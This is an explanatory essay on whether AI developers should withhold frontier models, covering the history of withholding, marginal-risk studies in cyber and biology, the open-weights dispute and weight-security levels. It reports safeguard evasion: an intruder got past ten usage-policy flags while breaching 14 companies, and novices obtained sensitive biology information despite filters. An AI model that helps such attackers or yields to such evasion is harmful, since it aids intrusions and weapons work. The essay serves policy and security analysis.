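# Withholding frontier AI models for security: what secrecy protects, how long it lasts, and who gains control

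## What an AI developer can keep secret, and from whom

Companies that build artificial intelligence sometimes decline to release a model, or to publish facts about it, because they fear what terrorists, criminals or hostile states would do with it. This practice, called withholding, mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Defenders argue that withholding allows time to prepare for misuse, while critics reply that it leaves a few companies to decide who may use the strongest systems. A developer has several kinds of secret to keep and several kinds of outsider to worry about, but both sides tend to speak of "the model" as one thing that is either released or withheld.

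A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between them. To train the model, a developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The developer then refines the model's behavior in a stage called post-training, for example by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Running the finished model takes much less work. A computer does arithmetic on the user's request with the weights and returns an answer.

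All that spending produces a file of weights, which costs almost nothing to copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, says that a competitor who obtained the weights could reuse or sell the model at "negligible marginal cost". The competitor would still have to pay for chips and electricity to run it, as the original developer does.

### Five things a developer can withhold

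A model's weights give an outsider more than any other secret a developer holds. Anyone who has them can run the model out of the developer's sight, retrain it for other purposes and undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Running the model still takes computing power and the skill to set it up. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that many people who can freely download a model lack the computing power to use or adapt it at scale. A would-be weapon maker also needs physical materials and laboratory skill, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it hard to assess how far such barriers still hold people back.

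An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that lets a developer train a better model, or the same model with less computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) partly describes one. Because a very large training run is too expensive to tune by trial and error, OpenAI developed ways of training that behave predictably as models grow. It forecast GPT-4's final error by fitting a curve to smaller runs, some of which used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The report gives the curve's formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power spent in training and L is the model's error, but it doesn't disclose the training method. Someone who learned the method would still need the chips, the data and engineers with tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which no document fully records. A laboratory with its own data center could therefore use such a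 secret at once, while a terrorist cell could not use it at all. A method can also be harder to guard than a model's weights, which are stored as files on a server, because one engineer may be able to explain it to another in conversation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) accordingly lists the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems.

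Critics can use a model's training data to examine what the model learned from, and anyone with a method and computing power can use it to train a similar model. How easily outsiders can rebuild a secret dataset depends on where the data came from. When OpenAI withheld the dataset behind its 2019 language model GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt it from the published description. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three up-votes, then removed Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They could not find out whether their filters matched OpenAI's, but a model trained on the substitute predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. By April 2023 people were downloading the substitute close to 500,000 times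 a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Rebuilding a dataset this way would be harder now, because an outsider cannot simply collect most of the newer kinds of training data from the web. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose, lists among these sources licensed data, users' own data, material written to order and machine-generated text.

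A developer can also withhold the use of a model. It may reserve the model for its own staff, known as internal deployment, or let outsiders send requests without giving them the weights. Users need no chips of their own or knowledge of machine learning, so access is what an ordinary criminal would most want. The developer filters and monitors requests and can revoke access, but people still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Outsiders can also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, though they started with models that were already trained. Distillation also requires a stronger model to imitate, so it can help a developer catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

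The last thing a developer can keep secret is that a capability exists. Knowing this doesn't by itself enable anyone to do anything, but a rival laboratory can learn from it that a line of research works, and a hospital or software company can learn what to prepare for. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities would help societies plan and help governments see when and where they had to intervene to keep control of advanced AI. He also thought it might intensify the race between developers. A company can hide a capability most easily while only its own staff use the model, and these are the models outsiders know least about.

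### Four audiences

Developers most often name terrorists and criminals as the people they want to keep secrets from. Few of them could train a frontier model, so methods and data are of little use to them, but the weights or the use of a finished model could help them a great deal. Their capabilities vary, however. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) groups organized criminals with state agencies and well-funded competitors as sophisticated adversaries, who can steal weights, distill a model, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a comparable foreign release. Withholding has its best chance against opportunists, who misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get.

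Rival companies already have chips and engineers, so they gain most from a developer's methods and data. Keeping these from them is ordinary trade secrecy, which protects the developer's profits but may not make anyone safer. Foreign states can have both a rival company's resources and an intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who stole a leading model's weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage.

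The remaining audience is the public and its government, the people whom withholding is supposed to protect. Some of them are defenders, who maintain software, run hospitals or secure power grids. They are also the easiest to keep out, because they do not break into data centers. Commey's model illustrates this imbalance by assuming that each audience has several independent routes to an equivalent capability, each succeeding at a constant yearly rate. The rates add up to a total, λ, so the chance of having an equivalent after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of such adversaries and 50% of such defenders would have a substitute. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured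 them. For an opportunist with no other route, λ is close to zero, so withholding the model keeps the capability out of reach.

The same weight file can therefore be safe from criminal gangs and exposed to intelligence services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while research indicates that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development, examine a scenario that depends on security being tight enough to keep models from non-state groups but loose enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's progress.

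### Open, closed and structured access

The usual terms do not capture every distinction that matters here. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. "Open source" has a stricter definition, which most downloadable models do not meet because their developers withhold the data and training code or attach restrictive licenses. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model, if at all, through the developer's interface. Structured access means letting outsiders use a model under conditions the developer enforces, such as identity checks, monitoring and limits on use.

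The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access to AI models, and people often call the lowest four "closed". At the lowest level, no outsider can use the model. At the fourth, customers can send it requests from their own software and even fine-tune it, that is, train it further for their own needs. A fraudster could therefore try to use the model at the fourth level but not at the lowest, while a spy who wants the weights faces the same task at both.

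The word "open" is also imprecise. Wan and colleagues score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about data, computing power, methods, risks and effects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of open weights, average 30, below the mean of 40.7 for all thirteen companies in the index. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also publish weights, average 81. So a company may make its weights available to everyone, including criminals and foreign states, and still tell the public very little about how it made them. Bostrom had already called openness "not a binary variable", because a developer can be open to different degrees about science, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The security case for withholding differs for each, since publishing a safety technique helps hardly anyone do harm, while publishing the weights of a dangerous model might.

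### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute took its present form on February 14, 2019, with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The post announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and said OpenAI would not release the trained model because of concerns about "malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but also withheld the training code and the full dataset, according to a report at the time by EFF, a digital-rights group. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes a staged release, with larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, meant to leave time to study risks between releases. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers saw a bid for attention that made OpenAI's work harder to check, while people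 in AI policy mostly approved. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the exercise was a way to create a precedent for when the stakes were higher. Before the November release, Gokaslan and Cohen, who had no prior experience in language modeling, trained their own full-size version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put the weights online. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, also announced a replication but decided against publishing it after talking with OpenAI and others. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without a release. Readers in a survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.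 The second explanation seems more likely, because a comparable model was free to download before the delay ended and no wave of abuse followed.

GPT-2 was an exception in a field that still published freely. Bostrom observed in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The report cited both competition and safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Other companies also disclose less than they did, and the average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from new questions and newly added companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which were scored in both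 years, lost 29, 37 and 14 points. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model to date, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public. Outsiders had been able to work from the detailed GPT-2 paper, but this time, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, they knew what the model could do but not how Anthropic had built it or what training techniques it had used.

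## The security argument for withholding a model, premise by premise

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 in 2019 and the reasons people now give for withholding far stronger models have the same structure. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model adds real ability to do grave harm.
2. The people who would do the harm cannot get equal help elsewhere.
3. Withholding the model keeps its help from them.
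4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. The harm that withholding prevents outweighs the good that people would have done with the model.

If all five premises are true of a model, its developer should withhold it. In its strongest form, the argument allows withholding to be temporary, since a delay is worth something if defenders use it. It also allows protection to be partial, since stopping amateurs can be worthwhile even if intelligence services get through. Even an unlikely harm can justify withholding. If withholding a model lowered the probability of a pandemic that would kill a million people by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 100 lives on average. Withholding is worthwhile when Δp × H > B, where Δp is the amount by which withholding lowers the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm, and B is the benefit people forgo. The argument fails if attackers can find equal help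 elsewhere or get access to the withheld model anyway, because Δp is then zero and the size of the harm makes no difference.

### Marginal risk

It makes sense to test the first two premises together, because a model can be very good at something dangerous and still add little to what people can already do. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what the same people could already cause by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what route. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this harm people already face and which defenses already limit it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the release would add, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the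 assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. They cautioned that a study can fail to show that a release increases a danger without proving that the danger is small. They judged that open models already posed considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people. Several of these researchers worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the framework favors neither side. An analyst can compare an open-weight release with web search, or with a closed model that has imperfect safeguards, and may get different answers.

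One weakness of the framework is that the comparison shifts each time somebody releases a model. Suppose that five developers reach the same dangerous ability within a year. The last four can each say truthfully that their release adds almost nothing, and the first can say that somebody else was about to release a similar model. All five release, and the public faces a danger that none of them counted. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) had already argued that researchers should leave such reasoning out and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule suits a government or an industry body that can bind every developer. It is less useful to a single company once a comparable model is free to download, because withholding its own model then does little to lower the probability of harm.

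### A cyberattack

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the risk that criminals would use open models to automate one part of breaking into companies' networks, the search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this search, and they needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. But defenders layered their protections, ran similar tools on their own systems and paid outsiders who reported flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and they rated the marginal risk low. They stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

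Models have since become much better at this work. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Real attacks have also changed. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly thirty organizations, and succeeded at a small number. A year later, Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by a hacktivist, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy. Each had attacked many victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

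So models do add ability, at least for attackers who lack skill or staff. It is harder to show that these attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article on the national-security site Lawfare, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi 2.5 was released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The evaluators found it competitive with both on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Uren concludes that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model.

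If that is right, withholding the newest model does little to prevent routine hacking. It could still hinder attackers looking for previously unknown flaws, as long as open-weight models remain worse at finding them.

### A biological weapon

The second case is someone with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Much of the relevant information was public before language models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information might not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which a novice lacks.

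Early experiments found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews several, including one in which the research organization RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But 15 teams is a small sample, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

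By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much models help beginners, and their results seem at first to conflict.

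In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who worked without models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

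*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble making a virus. They were taught only safety and how to use language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and frontier models with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models did help people get further through the intermediate steps. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the model group succeeded, against 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models often gave wrong answers on the parts that required analyzing genetic sequences,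 and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful source.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the models of 2025 were much better at answering questions than at getting a beginner through weeks of manual work. The laboratory result is also less reassuring than it looks. Because only nine people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the model could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range that also includes no improvement.

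Other evidence suggests a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the British institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that models that can write and run programs let experts test far more biological designs than before. Neither of the February studies measured how much a model helps a trained biologist.

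More ability need not produce a proportional increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if models made novices five times as successful in a future repeat of the laboratory trial. Nobody can check this judgment yet, but doubling the likelihood of such a large harm would be serious.

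In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Chatbots already on sale in 2025 could therefore supply much of this information, so withholding another model of the same quality would have changed little. The case for withholding is stronger if a model can do what those could not, such as reliably guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Today's models are more capable than those in either trial, so the trials cannot rule out that they can do this.

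### Closed access as a barrier

Withholding also has to keep a model's help from the people who would misuse it. A case from June 2026 shows how difficult that is once a model is on sale, even if its weights stay secret. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, obtained the working files of an intruder who had used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. By Uren's account, the man was not very skilled. He edited his own résumé, with his full name and location, on a compromised server he was using to launch attacks. He gave the models vague instructions and left much of the technical work to them. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine breaches of the usage rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and according to Uren he got past all ten.

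Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and had a store of other stolen copies. An identity check at sign-up would have missed him because it would have vetted the copies' owners. Most of the flags came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money from it.

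The case is strong evidence that keeping a model closed does not by itself keep criminals from using it. Security professionals make the same technical requests every day to protect their clients, and a developer who sees only the request often cannot tell whether a professional or a criminal sent it. The OALABS researchers thought that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to older or less restrictive models.

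The case is weaker evidence about withholding a model entirely, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put both models on sale. It tests the safeguards around a released model, and an outsider like this man would have no access to one that a company kept for its own staff. Uren believes the intruder could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer. That is plausible but untested. Selection is also a problem, because the researchers found this intruder through his carelessness, and people whom the safeguards turned away left no hacked companies to study. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group found hackers of all skill levels working mostly with closed models and easily bypassing the safeguards. The same caution applies to that finding, because Talos examined AI sessions that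 hackers had exposed online by accident.

Closed access does leave the developer some control. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign of September 2025, which it could not have done if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing weights: identity checks on users, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model. These measures will stop some attackers and only slow others, so selling access to a closed model lowers the probability of harm less than keeping the model in-house does. But keeping it in-house also denies it to every defender outside the company.

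### What nobody can undo

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing weights is irreversible. Meta tried to restrict who could obtain its LLaMA model in early 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the attempt to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A developer that offers a model through an interface can switch off access, but it cannot take back what users have already learned or copied.

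Irreversibility matters partly because a test before release measures only what people can do with the model at that time. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. As people learn to use models better, the same weights may become more useful to an attacker. Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure describes the model before anyone retrains it.

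However, withholding a model can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital suffers an attack that the model would have helped it prevent, releasing the model later does not repair the damage. A published model also matters less as better ones appear. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to test a model thoroughly and release it in stages. But by itself it is not evidence that the model is dangerous, and it can't justify withholding a model that the evidence shows to be harmless.

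### When sharing helps the defense

When a developer withholds a model, people lose some ordinary benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending private records to anyone, and that scientists need the weights for several kinds of research on how models work and fail. These benefits are hard to weigh against a small chance of catastrophe. CSET observed that people facing this uncertainty tend to rely on the priority they already hold, whether innovation, security or a fair distribution of power.

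Withholding a model can also weaken security, because defenders could have used it too. Shevlane and Dafoe studied this problem for published research. They ask whether attackers are able to use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Published weights, for example, are especially useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train one. The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and what it takes to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

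Software does well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch, a small code change that removes the flaw completely, within weeks, and the vendor can send it to millions of computers over the internet. This is why security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw before the public. Flaws in physical systems can be harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003, which building owners could fix only by replacing the lock systems. Even a software patch helps only if users install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren notes that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is shrinking.

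With biological weapons the advantage usually lies with the attacker, because people cannot be patched the way software can. Scientists have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Some viruses, including HIV, have no vaccine. Knowing how to make a weapon also does not necessarily help anyone defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe draw a comparison with nuclear engineering, where the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the strongest defenses against biological weapons may come at the stages where an attacker who already has the information must act on it. But these defenses take years to build, and publishing a dangerous model does little to speed that up.

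Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. One of their reasons was that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. However, they were writing about research papers, and a modern model can also look for flaws and help fix them. This strengthens the case for giving strong models to software defenders, but helps much less in biology, where finding a weakness is quicker than fixing it.

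### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering a response, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of distilling American models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter opposing restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which had not signed at first.

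Much of the letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, the signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks, and many separate teams can find and repair flaws in open models. The signers also deny that closed models are safe by default. Criminals can breach or misuse closed models, the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They ask the government to expand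 access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They regard distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against its unlawful uses.

The point about defenders is the strongest of these, but it supports less than the signers want. A hospital's security team needs to use a capable model, and a developer can allow that through structured access without publishing the weights. The signers argue that defenders would then depend on a few companies, but this is more an objection to concentrated control than a claim about whether attackers or defenders would win.

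On Monday, July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to critics who had accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models, writing that it "has never advocated for a ban". He does not ask the government to prohibit open-weight models as a category or to stop American businesses from using Chinese ones. He considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he argues that a ban on business use would not stop people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second concern is misuse in cyberattacks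 or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them after release.

He asks for three measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against industrial-scale distillation, and all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part, and he thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. He also wants testing to settle whether open models are in fact more dangerous, and he mentions research on training methods that might make them safer. His position is milder than his critics described, but it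 is not neutral toward open weights. Testing before release has little point unless failing models can be held back, and an open-weight model that cannot keep its safeguards would presumably fail more often than a closed one.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open-weight models, and the export controls Amodei wants would limit its sales to China. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, while Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish open-weight models of their own. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Measures against distillation would also help that business by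 making Anthropic's models harder to copy. Commercial interest does not explain every signature, since OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's largest rivals in closed models, both signed.

The two sides disagree less directly than it seems. Amodei rejects the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but the letter's safety claims are mostly qualified with "may". Its specific argument about attackers and defenders comes from cybersecurity, where vendors can patch what defenders find, and does not mention biology. Amodei's main counterexample is biological. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defense would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines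 into production. Each side could be right about its own example, but publishing a model's weights releases its cyber and biological abilities together.

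## Keeping the weights: theft, leaks and copying through the interface

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. Weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing about 750 words with a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

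### Where the copies are

A developer cannot lock the weights away, because a chip can compute an answer only if it has weights in its memory. RAND put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, and a single AI chip holds at most a few hundred gigabytes. To run a two-terabyte model on chips with 200 gigabytes each, the developer has to split it across at least ten of them. Ten chips can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a company with millions of customers loads the same weights onto many machines. These machines have to stay online because customers expect answers at any hour.

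According to RAND, a developer has to protect a model in five settings: training, research on the trained model, the company's own use of it, serving customers, and installation on another organization's computers. A thief gains as much from a forgotten research copy as from the one in the best-guarded data center. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to move them into data centers.

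The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The developer can ease this conflict with software that lets employees run the model but not copy it, since most need only its answers. No such arrangement exists for methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they are spread across source code, documents and experimental systems.

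Model weights are harder to steal because the file is large. The time needed to copy them is T = S/r, where S is the size of the file and r is the rate at which data leaves the developer's network. Two terabytes take about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. Written answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a developer could limit the outgoing rate and still serve customers. Some of RAND's experts called rate limits extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. A limit has to leave room for the answers to all customers at once, and a patient thief can copy the weights slowly enough to stay below it.

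### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It collected 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It used this work to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers each should stop. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

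| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying the weights difficult, two independent layers of defense |
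| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A developer that can stop a terrorist group may still lose its weights to a state. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10% chance of getting through any one layer of defense and an intelligence agency has a 70% chance. If the layers are independent, the chances multiply, so two layers let the terrorists through 1% of the time and the agency 49% of the time. Eight layers cut the agency's chance to about 6%. Real layers are rarely independent, because a bribed administrator may be able to open several at once.

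States have several advantages over a terrorist group. They keep stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Finding one in a widely used program is expensive, but an agency can then use it against many targets at little extra cost. An agency can also place its own candidate in a job at the company or tap its communications. If the company is on the state's own territory, the state can use its power there directly. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for the attackers in the first three levels of the table but feasible for states.

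How much a state wants the model also matters. SL4 is meant to withstand the kind of operation that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 the handful of operations that it gives top priority. A company that announces that its model is too powerful to release may make stealing it one of those top priorities.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by the end of 2025, but that is only weak reassurance. Many of the national-security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

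### What laboratories have reached

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Its experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Outsiders have little evidence of how far companies' security has progressed, and the speaker at FAR.AI noted that nobody states the levels publicly. Anthropic made the clearest statement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as covering both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Under its policy at the time, the company aimed to stop attackers including criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies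 and employees. It included state programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, and it excluded the most sophisticated insiders. That target is close to RAND's SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, also puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3, though neither judgment is an independent audit.

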